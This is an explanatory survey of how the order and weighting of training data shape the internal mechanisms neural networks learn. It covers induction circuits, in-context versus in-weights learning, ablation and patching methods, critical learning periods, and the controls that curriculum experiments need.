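# How the order and weighting of training data change the mechanisms a neural network learns

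## What is a network's mechanism, and what is a curriculum?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Often more than one solution fits the examples. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, gave small networks a list of labeled items, followed by one item from the list whose label the network had to supply. With about 10,000 item–label pairs in the training set, some networks copied the label from the list and others recalled it from the values set in training. Either method can answer the training questions almost perfectly. Across some 250 runs that differed only in their random seed, few networks fell between these two outcomes.

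The two kinds of network behave alike in training but have different mechanisms. A mechanism, or circuit, is the set of internal components that produce a given behaviour, together with the way they interact. A curriculum is any plan for changing which examples the network sees as training proceeds. Experiments can test whether a curriculum determines which mechanism a network ends up with, but understanding them requires some knowledge of how training works and what a network contains.

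### Training

A network's adjustable values are called its weights. They start as random numbers, so the untrained network's answers are useless. At each training step, a program draws a small batch of examples (128 in Nguyen and Reddy's runs), runs the network on them and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers were. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss on one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01.

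The program then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_{B_t}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch at that step, $L_{B_t}$ is the average loss on the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the update. Most large training runs use a refinement of this rule. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and at every position the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

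A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved partway through training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) saved one every 100 steps over 19,900 steps, which let them examine the network at each stage. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. Two runs on the same task may end with different mechanisms only because their seeds differ, so comparing one run with a curriculum to one run without it gives weak evidence about the curriculum's effect.

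### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments use transformers, the design behind current language models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design for non-specialists. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then refines it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream.

Each layer usually has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. The feed-forward part (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, so later components can use the output of earlier ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

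An attention head works by matching. At position $t$ it forms a query vector, and it forms a key vector for position $t$ and every position before it. The closeness of each match between query and key determines an attention weight $A_{t,j}$; these weights are never negative and sum to 1. The head then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in those proportions, and writes the result at position $t$:

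$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Queries and keys settle where the information comes from, and values settle what the head transfers.

### The induction circuit

The best-studied transformer mechanism is the one that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined and tracked through training. It continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Given the string "A B C D A", it predicts B, in these steps:

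1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At the position of B it writes a record that the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head acts at the final A. Its query encodes the current token, A, and its keys encode the records from the earlier layer. The match falls on the position of B.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position into the residual stream of the final A, which raises the score of B as the next token.

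The circuit needs two layers because the match relies on a record that an earlier layer has to write. It works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it is a procedure that a table of common word pairs could not replace. Nguyen and Reddy's networks could use one attention layer only because their inputs packed each item and its label into a single token, which let a head match item to item directly and read off the label. When item and label occupy separate tokens, the two-step circuit is needed again, because the label's position needs a record of the item before it.

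Researchers look for induction heads with a prefix-matching score. They feed the network a sequence of $s$ random tokens and then repeat it, $r_1 r_2 \dots r_s r_1 r_2 \dots r_{s-1}$. At each token in the second copy they record how much attention the head pays to the token that came next in the first copy, and they average. Şahin and colleagues write the score for head $h$ in layer $l$ as

$$\text{PrefixMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(l,h)}_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

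Position $s+i$ holds the second occurrence of $r_i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first. A perfect head scores 1. With $s = 25$, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03. The tokens are random so that the network cannot rely on which words usually go together.

A high score is not enough, since a head can attend to the right place and copy nothing. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore adds a copying score, the head's direct contribution to the correct token's score, and counts a head as an induction head only if it exceeds the 95th percentile on both measures. This rule works for classifying heads within one finished network, but it would work poorly for comparing training runs, because no more than 5% of heads can pass it, however many have learned induction.

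### In-context and in-weights learning

In-context learning (ICL) means solving a task from information in the input, without changing the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) means solving it from associations stored in the weights during training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) designed the task that much later work builds on. The network sees eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query image to label. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorise the label. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character also appears three times among the eight, so the network can instead copy the label from the input.

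*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) puts the contrast formally. An in-weights predictor is a stored function of the query, $\hat{y} = g(x)$. An in-context predictor can only mix the labels $y_j$ that the context supplies:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_j a_j\, y_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j a_j = 1$$

An induction head is one way to produce the proportions $a_j$. It puts nearly all the weight on the label that follows the matching item.

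Real networks are harder to classify. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that ICL can draw on stored information, and that simple copying can look like recall. They also found that ICL can fade with further training, so whether a network uses ICL or recall may depend on when in training it is tested. Work on language models often uses the term "ICL" even more loosely. Olsson and colleagues measure it as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. A large difference shows that the extra context helped, but not how the network used it.

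### How researchers identify a mechanism

When copying and recall both give the right answer, training accuracy cannot show which one a network uses. Researchers can distinguish them with an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs unlike the training data, built so that different mechanisms give different answers. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) uses four such tests on a version of the character task with two labelled examples and a query. The paper also considers a hybrid mechanism, in which the network recalls the query's label but can output it only if that label appears in the context. In the table, "fails" means no better than chance.

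| Test sequence | Copying from context | Recall from weights | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | correct | correct | correct |
| Labels replaced by 0 and 1 | correct | fails | fails |
| Query's character and label both absent from context | fails | correct | fails |
| Correct label present, next to the wrong character | fails | correct | correct |
| The two context labels swapped | swapped label | trained label | trained label |

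The swapped-label test is especially useful for a network that contains both copying and recall, because it shows which one dominates. But all of this evidence is behavioural. Two quite different circuits could produce the same results, and a sufficiently unusual input may trigger behaviour that plays no part in the network's ordinary answers.

To make a linear probe, a researcher records a vector of activations $h$ (the values a network computes while it runs) and fits a simple classifier, such as $\sigma(u \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1, to predict some property of the input. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network that takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three internal units holding $i+j$, $i+j+k$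 and $k$. Its output depends only on the unit holding $i+j+k$. Because a probe recovers $i+j$ perfectly, an observer might conclude that the network adds in two stages, yet deleting the unit that holds $i+j$ would not change any answer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses to confirm with interventions.

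Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher disables a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and sees which behaviour suffers. If the network can no longer predict B after "A B C D A", the component was necessary for that prediction, at least on the inputs tested. The result can depend on the type of ablation. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation from one that removes a head's output but keeps every later head's attention pattern unchanged. Fully ablating the previous-token head breaks the idealised circuit above. If the later attention patterns are kept unchanged, the induction head still attends to B and the circuit still works, so the previous-token head appears unnecessary.

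Redundancy also complicates ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Ablating one head at a time will therefore underestimate the importance of both the main head and its backups.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity from a run on a different input. For example, the clean input might be "A B C D A" and the corrupted one "E B C D A", in which the last token has no earlier match. The researcher runs the clean input and saves the previous-token head's output at B, then runs the corrupted input with that output pasted in. The position of B now carries the information that A came before it, so the induction head attends to that position and the network predicts B again. Patching in this direction tests whether a component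 is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary.

The result depends on the pair of inputs. Had the corrupted string been "E B C D F", the same patch would have done nothing, because the final token's query would be for F. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports claims only about the prompts used, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption and success measure can change the conclusion. Patching and ablation can also give different results without either being wrong. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, patching one restores the answer, but removing only one doesn't change it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that such cases exist for any number of components of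 two or more.

No single method is enough to identify a network's mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) make a reasonably complete case by combining three in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They compare a network's predictions with those of four ideal strategies, check that its attention patterns fit the best match, and then ablate the connections between components one at a time to trace the circuit.

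### Three ways to change the data

The idea of a curriculum came into machine learning from the study of how people and animals learn, with easy material preparing the ground for hard material, as *Machine Psychology* (2023) recounts. Experiments on mechanisms use the word more broadly, and they change the data in ways that are easy to confuse. Let $p_t(x)$ be the chance that example $x$ appears at step $t$, and $w_t(x)$ its weight in the loss. The total exposure to $x$ over the whole run is

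$$E(x) = \sum_t p_t(x)\, w_t(x)$$

**Reordering** changes the sequence of training examples but not how many times each one appears, so $E(x)$ stays fixed for every example. For example, two runs might each train on the same 2,000 texts once, one in shuffled order and the other from shortest to longest.

**Staging** means training on one distribution of data first and another later, with an abrupt or gradual change between them. For example, a network might first see only sequences that copying can solve, then only sequences that require recall. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) stages its tasks by a common rule, moving to the next stage once test accuracy passes a threshold. A staged run is also a reordering if its data totals match those of a shuffled run, but they usually don't.

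**Reweighting** changes how much some examples or tokens count in the loss, or how often they appear. Chan and colleagues change how often examples appear by varying the share of bursty sequences. Şahin and colleagues change the loss by dropping every token that the network could predict by finding an earlier copy of the same two-token sequence. These tokens make up 31.7% of the training text. The network still reads them in the usual order, but it isn't trained to predict them.

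A result about one kind of curriculum may not carry over to the others. Reordering does not change the total loss function over the dataset, so a lasting difference between two runs must come from the path the weights took or from chance, which is why the seeds matter. Reweighting changes the loss function. If the tokens that copying would predict no longer count toward the loss, an induction circuit does little to reduce it, whatever the order of the data, so the circuit's absence at the end of training is not evidence that order matters. Staging combines reordering and reweighting. A network whose last stage contains only recall problems may lose a copying circuit that it would have kept on mixed data, because nothing in the current data sustains it. Under threshold rules, a run that learns quickly leaves the first stage early, so two runs of the same curriculum can see different amounts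 of each kind of data.

Each design therefore needs its own comparison run. For a staged curriculum, the natural comparison is a run on the same data in shuffled order, but this doesn't show whether the curriculum changed the mechanism or only how soon it formed. For reweighting, Şahin and colleagues trained another network with the same number of tokens dropped from the loss, but at random positions. This separates the effect of dropping particular tokens from the effect of having fewer tokens in the loss.

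## Why can data order matter at all?

Reordering the training data can affect the final network only through the path the weights take. The simplest case is two updates, one on batch A and one on batch B.

### Swapping two updates

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two batches' losses at the starting weights $\theta_0$. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which give the change in each gradient when the weights move a little. Training on A first moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. The update on B then uses the gradient at this new position, which is about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. The two updates together lead to

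$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

The opposite order gives the same expression with $H_A g_B$ in the last term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

The term $H_B g_A$ measures how the step on A changes the gradient for B. The term $H_A g_B$ measures the reverse effect, and order matters only to the extent that the two differ. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that, for smooth losses, the error in this formula is at most proportional to $\eta^3$. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) shows that, for longer sequences too, all orders of a set of batches agree to first order in the step size and begin to differ at second order.

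For example, suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, the loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ on batch A and $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ on batch B, and the step size is $\eta = 0.1$. Starting from $\theta = 0.5$, training on A then B gives 0.505, while training on B then A gives 0.495. The gap is $\eta^2 = 0.01$, and each run ends slightly nearer the minimum of the batch it used last.

Sweeney used the formula to predict which of two fine-tuning orders would give a language model the lower loss on a third dataset. Both orders used the same batches. On instruction data, the prediction's accuracy fell from 98.1% with one step on each dataset to 73.1% with 20 steps on each. The main tests trained only 1–2% of the weights. They measured loss, so they give no evidence about mechanisms.

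The derivation also assumes that each update depends only on the current gradient, a limitation that *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) points out. Most large runs use optimizers with memory, such as AdamW, which move the weights along a running average of recent gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that the effect of order is then proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. By the end of a 16-step window with typical settings, the first batch's gradient has had 0.815 of its full effect, and the last batch's only 0.100. Much of this difference is a delay, because the running average still holds the late gradients and keeps applying them after the window closes.

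Even so, the noise can be large enough to mislead. The same paper compared two mixtures of mathematics and code for fine-tuning a small Llama model, with 25 shuffles of each. At the highest of three learning rates, the average difference in loss between the mixtures was 0.0013, and the standard deviation due to shuffling was 0.0042. Comparing just one shuffle of each mixture gave a difference with the opposite sign from the average 43.7% of the time.

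### One minimum, several minima, or a valley

A small shift early in training may not last. In the one-weight example, suppose the two runs use identical batches after the swap. Each further pair of updates multiplies the gap between them by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so after 20 pairs the gap of 0.01 has shrunk to about 0.00015. The gap shrinks because the slope on either side of the minimum moves both runs toward it.

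When a loss has several minima, reordering the data can shift the weights enough to change which minimum training reaches. The loss $\tfrac14(\theta^2-1)^2$ has minima at −1 and 1, separated by a hill at 0. Runs at −0.005 and 0.005 go to −1 and 1 respectively, because the loss curves downward near the top of the hill and each step there widens the gap between them. If the two minima correspond to different mechanisms, a reordering that moves the weights across the boundary changes which mechanism the network learns.

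Random shuffling makes large shifts less likely because the order terms point in different directions from one step to the next. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) describes their sum under shuffling as a random walk, which grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a fixed, repeated order can make the sum grow in proportion to the number of steps. In LeDoux's modular arithmetic experiment, discussed in a later section, the order-dependent part made up about 85% of the cumulative gradient norm in each epoch (one pass through the training data), even under shuffling. This is not its share of the final result, because terms that later cancel still count toward the norm.

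Neural networks often have a third kind of landscape, a continuous valley of equally good solutions. The loss pulls the weights into the valley but doesn't move them along it, so their final position can still depend on early training.

### Two pathways that share a task

A network with two parallel pathways shows how this works. Each pathway has two weights in series, both equal to $a$, and contributes $u = a^2$ to the output. The output is $u_1 + u_2$, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at a rate of $a(1-u_1-u_2)$, so each pathway's contribution changes at the rate

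$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 2u_i(1 - u_1 - u_2)$$

Both pathways start at 0.01. If they train together, they grow equally and end at 0.5 each. Now suppose pathway 1 gets no input until $u_2$ reaches 0.98. Pathway 1 is still at 0.01 when its input arrives, and the remaining error is only 0.01. Training ends with $u_1$ near 0.01 and $u_2$ near 0.99.

Both pathways have the same proportional growth rate, $2(1-u_1-u_2)$, so the ratio $u_1/u_2$ stays constant once both are active, at 1 to 98 in the second run. Both networks have zero loss and give the same answer whenever both pathways receive the input, but ablating pathway 1 halves the first network's output and barely affects the second's.

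Pathway 1 stops growing because no error is left to correct, not because it has lost its ability to learn. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also distinguishes this kind of competition, in which one half of a network compensates for a defect in the other, from a loss of trainability in the whole network.

This comparison changes exposure as well as order, since pathway 1 receives less input in the second run. A fairer test blocks each pathway in turn for the same length of time and then trains both. If a blocked pathway stops learning but its output still counts, the first pathway to learn learns nearly the whole task, and reversing the stages reverses the result. If a blocked pathway contributes nothing, each pathway learns the task alone and reaches 0.98. When both are then trained, their combined output overshoots the target and each shrinks back to 0.5, whichever went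 first. Order affects the final result here only if what one pathway has learned reduces the error available to the other.

### Deep linear networks

The example is a small case of a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only a linear function, but its weights multiply one another, so its learning is nonlinear. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how it proceeds. They split the task into modes, each pairing a pattern in the inputs with the output pattern that it predicts. For uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting weights, the modes evolve independently. In a network with one hidden layer, a mode of strength $s$ follows

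$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

where $u$ is how much of the mode the network has learned and $\tau$ sets the time scale. Growth is slow while $u$ is small, then fast, then slow again as $u$ approaches $s$. The learning time is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so strong modes come first. With $\tau = 1$ and a start at 0.01, a mode of strength 1 is half learned at time 2.3 and one of strength 0.25 at time 6.4. An interruption between those times would affect the weaker mode far more.

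In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) applied these dynamics to a network that adds the outputs of two pathways, each a chain of weight matrices. They derived an equation for each mode in each pathway and checked it against ordinary training. The critical periods in the title are stretches of training in which missing or altered data leave a lasting effect. The term comes from biology, where covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life can permanently impair its vision.

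One of their networks had four layers per pathway and learned to map 8 inputs to 15 output features. They stopped pathway B from learning for 150 epochs, starting at different times:

- A deficit from the first epoch left every mode in pathway A.
- A deficit from epoch 400 gave pathway A only the four weakest modes, which the network had not yet learned. The pathways shared the others equally.
- A deficit from epoch 750 had almost no effect.

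The overall input–output function was the same each time, so the mechanism changed without changing the behaviour. Networks with tanh or ReLU nonlinearities gave similar results, although with ReLU the middle deficit also slightly affected partly learned modes.

The late deficit was harmless because Kleinman and colleagues froze pathway B's weights but kept using its output, so pathway A had no new error to learn from. In the two-weight example, completely cutting off pathway 1's input after both pathways have reached 0.5 would make pathway 2 grow to 1. When the input returned, pathway 1 would shrink to about 0.33 and pathway 2 to about 0.67. A late deficit can therefore have a lasting effect if it creates a new error.

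Greater depth strengthens the competition between pathways. With $D$ equal weights in series, a pathway of size $u$ grows at a rate of $D\,u^{2-2/D}$ times the error, so when $D$ is above 2, the larger pathway grows faster even relative to its size. The table shows the final sizes of two pathways if $u_1$ is 0.01 and $u_2$ is 0.1 when both become active.

| Weights in series | Final $u_1$ | Final $u_2$ |
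|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.984 |

Kleinman and colleagues found the same trend in simulations with depths from 2 to 13. They also studied a task in which training history changes the network's answers. The network had to fill in a 100 × 100 table from 2,000 known entries. It trained first on a table that combined ten independent patterns, then on one that combined five. A three-layer network that spent too long on the first table kept extra patterns and did worse on the missing entries of the second, even after 30,000 more epochs. The extra patterns could survive because they were consistent with the known entries. Starting with a simpler table did no harm. A one-layer network showed no effect, but only because it cannot infer missing entries at all.

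### Early blur and warm starts

The linear models came after experiments on image classifiers. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the first part of training, they blurred the images by shrinking each one from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on clear images for 160 epochs, as many as a comparison network trained only on clear images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40–60 epochs, final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors as the comparison network made.

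The comparison network never saw blurred images, so this experiment both staged the training data and added to it. A second experiment always blurred the images for 40 epochs but varied when the blur started. The damage was greatest when the blur started around epoch 30 and was small or absent when it started later, so the timing of the blur mattered as well as the amount.

The damage also depended on the kind of deficit. Networks recovered fully from a stage of training on upside-down images or scrambled labels, and pure noise did less damage than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred images contain enough information to train the network, but train it to do without fine detail. They also estimated how strongly the output depended on each layer's weights. Networks trained without blur relied mostly on their middle layers, while those trained on blurred images until epoch 100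 relied more on higher layers, even after 160 further epochs on clear images. This suggests that the blur led to a different mechanism, though these estimates can't identify the circuit involved.

Degrading images early in training is not always harmful. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) imitated the gradual improvement of infant sight by limiting sharpness, contrast and colour at first. The resulting networks relied more on shape when classifying images, and limiting contrast alone was enough to produce this effect. Only a comparison with a network trained on the same images in shuffled order could show whether the order mattered.

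In a warm start, a network trains first on part of a clean dataset and then on all of it. Ash and Adams found in 2019 that such a network generalised worse than one trained on everything from the start. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) reproduced both this and the blur result with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. In the warm-start experiment, the network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then on the full set for 160 epochs. More epochs on the small set led to lower final accuracy, and the drop was larger than the one from blur. This experiment also combines staging with unequal exposure, since the warm-started network saw those 1,000 images many more times than the others.

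Pawlak also found that both gaps depend strongly on the learning rate, which falls by 3% per epoch in these experiments. A network that first sees clear images at epoch 100 therefore starts learning from them at about 5% of the original rate. Resetting the rate to its initial value when the data changed eliminated the warm-start gap and made the blur gap much smaller.

Small steps late in training probably account for much of the critical period effect that Achille and colleagues found. They rejected this explanation because the effect also appeared with a constant learning rate. But that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of their usual starting rate, and Pawlak found that restarting at a low rate made recovery worse. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also supports the explanation, because it found that raising the effective learning rate (the step size relative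 to the size of the weights) again during training improved generalisation.

Recovered accuracy does not prove that the original mechanism has returned. When Pawlak degraded only some of the ten classes early in training, the final network often confused those classes with others, even when its overall accuracy was high. Raising the learning rate also helped less in this setting.

### What can erase the effect of order

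Large steps can also undo an imbalance between pathways. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that if each pathway has more than two layers, solutions that rely on one pathway lie in sharper parts of the valley than balanced ones. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. It oscillates, which moves signal from the strong pathway to the weak one. For the four-weight pathways in the table, the lopsided solution becomes unstable at a step size of about 0.51, and the even split at about 0.71. With two weights per pathway, the curvature is the same at every split, so the imbalance remains. Kim and Lee created the imbalance through the starting weights rather than the data, but the curvature depends only on the current weights.

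Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, is less reliable at erasing the effect of order. In the two-weight example, it shrinks both pathways without changing their ratio. With four weights in series in each pathway, the squared weights add up to 5.7 for an even split and 4 for a single pathway, so decay favours the pathway that is already ahead. Decay can erase the effect of order when one mechanism needs smaller weights than the other, because it then pushes the network towards that mechanism whatever order the data came in. In the blur experiments, Achille and colleagues found that more weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp, but did not remove it.

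The effect of noise depends on where it enters. Random errors in the target multiply both pathways' weights by the same factor, so in the two-weight example no amount of this noise changes their ratio. Randomly silencing whole pathways does change it, because relying on one pathway then increases the loss, and the weights end up equal. Dropout, the usual version of this, silences individual units and seems to have a weaker effect. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) trained ResNet-18 on 10% of the data for 1,000 epochs and then on all of it. Dropout raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points with this warm start and by 10.1 points without it, so it narrowed the gap between the two training methods by only 0.8 points.

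Longer training can remove the effect of data order only if something still changes the weights. In the two-pathway example, the weights stop changing once the error reaches zero, so further training has no effect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which errors remain in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They first trained a network on handwritten digits with some classes much rarer than others, then continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The more uneven the classes were in the first stage, the longer the network took to learn the rare ones in the second. It eventually learned them, but prolonged training on mostly rare classes made it forget the common ones. The later data overwrote the effect of the earlier data, which is different from reaching a solution that does not depend on order.

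More informative data can remove that dependence. In the table-completion task, Kleinman and colleagues found that the first stage had no lasting effect when the network had 3,000 or 4,000 known entries instead of 2,000. The extra entries ruled out solutions that kept the old patterns, so the network found the correct five.

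## How can faster learning be told from a different mechanism?

Suppose two networks start from the same weights and train on the same examples, one in shuffled order and the other with the easy examples first. There are four possible outcomes:

1. The same mechanism forms in both networks, but sooner in one. This is a speed effect.
2. The networks rely on different mechanisms for a time, and more training removes the difference.
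3. The networks reach the same loss with different mechanisms, and more training leaves the difference in place. This is a mechanism effect.
4. One network finds a solution that the other fails to find within any practical budget.

The lopsided two-pathway network in the previous section shows a lasting difference at equal loss. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) gives an example of a solution that a network reaches only under some training orders. The task is exclusive-or (XOR), a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the case where both inputs are 1 first appears late in training, the network usually learns ordinary "or", which fits the other three cases, and then cannot adjust its weights to fit the fourth. In most experiments, though, a stuck network is hard to tell from a very slow one, because neither has reached the solution when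 training ends.

### Two invented learning curves

Suppose accuracy on a test of copying is $1-e^{-t/500}$ after $t$ steps with a curriculum, and $1-e^{-t/1500}$ with shuffled data.

| Step | Curriculum | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86% | 49% |
| 3,000 | 99.8% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.9% |

The shuffled curve is the curriculum curve stretched by a factor of three. If the components at step 3,000 of the shuffled run match those at step 1,000 of the curriculum run, the curriculum only sped up learning. A researcher who stopped at step 1,000 would still conclude that the curriculum had made the network much more reliant on copying. Ablation at that step would seem to confirm this, since removing the copying heads would reduce the curriculum network's accuracy far more than the shuffled network's.

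Comparing the two networks at step 10,000 can also mislead. Both score almost 100%, but they may still use different mechanisms. If copying fades with further training, the faster network may already have lost it while the slower one still has it, even though both go through the same stages.

### What to hold equal

Both runs should train on each example the same total number of times, but many curricula are far from meeting this condition. If a network spends the first 80% of training on the easiest fifth of the examples and the rest on all of them, it trains on each easy example 21 times as often as each hard one. Even a plain reshuffle may change the examples slightly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Its code shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so the same text is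 cut in different places for each seed.

Both runs should also end with training on the same data distribution, continued until their scores stop changing. Otherwise, a run that ends on hard examples will be tuned to hard examples. A researcher can do this and keep exposure equal by first showing both networks the same examples in different orders, then giving both an identical stage of mixed data.

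Reversing the curriculum shows whether its direction matters. If easy-first and hard-first training both beat shuffled training, the benefit can't come from easy material preparing the network for hard material. A later section covers studies that use this control in language-model pretraining.

Another control keeps the curriculum's pacing but chooses the examples at random. Many curricula start with a small set of examples and enlarge it. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, point out that starting with a small set acts like a higher learning rate early in training, so the learning rate should be tuned separately for each condition. They trained a modest image classifier on 3,000 pictures of small mammals, with 50 repetitions per condition. Random examples with the curriculum's pacing did about as well as ordinary training, while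 training on easy examples first sped up learning and led to higher final accuracy, so the benefit in this experiment came from the choice of examples rather than the pacing.

### Equal loss and different networks

Comparing networks at equal loss, as well as at equal step, removes much of the effect of speed. The remaining differences can still be large. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. The runs differed only in their seed, which set both the initial weights and the data order. Each network then learned a new task about angles from questions that each used only cities in the Americas or only cities outside them. The final test mixed cities from the two regions.

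The pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. To match loss more closely, Yang and Park compared 266 of the runs when each first reached a loss of about 0.96, which took the slowest run 2.9 times as many steps as the fastest. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and it correlated at 0.84 with the accuracy each run reached from its final checkpoint. The runs therefore differed in accuracy not only because some were further along.

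Only the out-of-distribution mixed test revealed the differences between networks. On new questions of the kind used in training, the median network scored 0.89, and many networks that failed the mixed test did well. In a causal test, Yang and Park trained two weak networks to reproduce a strong network's activity after the fifth of six layers, and continued this training while the networks learned the angle task. Their mixed-test accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to reproduce the strong network's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07. The experiment shows that the internal representation of the cities mattered, but it doesn't identify the circuit that used it.

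### Many seeds, including the failures

Suppose 6 of 10 shuffled runs and 8 of 10 curriculum runs end with a copying mechanism. If the curriculum had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about 63% of the time. If the counts were 60 and 80 out of 100 instead, it would appear about 0.3% of the time.

Researchers often leave out runs that never learned the task, since a failed network has no working mechanism to study. This can make a curriculum seem to change the mechanism when it only helps more runs succeed. Suppose 50 of 100 seeds favour copying and 50 favour recall. On shuffled data, all the copying runs succeed but only 10 of the recall runs do, so copying accounts for 50 of the 60 successes, or 83%. A curriculum that makes the other 40 recall runs succeed lowers this share to 50%, without changing the mechanism of any run that already worked. Reporting the number of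 failures beside the mechanism counts would reveal the problem. This matters for one experiment in a later section, which analyses 22 seeds selected from 100.

### A large test of curricula

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, set a good standard for these controls. They trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They ranked images by how reliably networks classify them when they are left out of the training data. They combined three orders (easy first, hard first and random) with 180 pacing functions, which set how many images the network can draw on at each step. They trained three networks for 35,200 steps each on every one of the 540 combinations, and did this for both CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100.

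With so many combinations, some will beat ordinary training by luck. The best of 180 equally good methods will typically score about 2.7 standard deviations above their average. So Wu and colleagues also ran ordinary training 540 times and made three baselines: the average of all the runs, the best of 180 three-run averages, and the average of the top three runs. Many curricula beat the overall average, but none significantly beat the baselines that allowed for the same amount of searching. The three orders did about equally well, and on CIFAR-10 a random order had the highest average accuracy.

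Easy-first training did help under two conditions, one of which was a very short budget of 352 or 1,760 steps. The advantage was gone at 17,600 steps, as expected if easy-first training only speeds up learning, although each budget was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. At 352 steps, adding examples in random order at a similar pace also beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit came from starting with a small set of examples.

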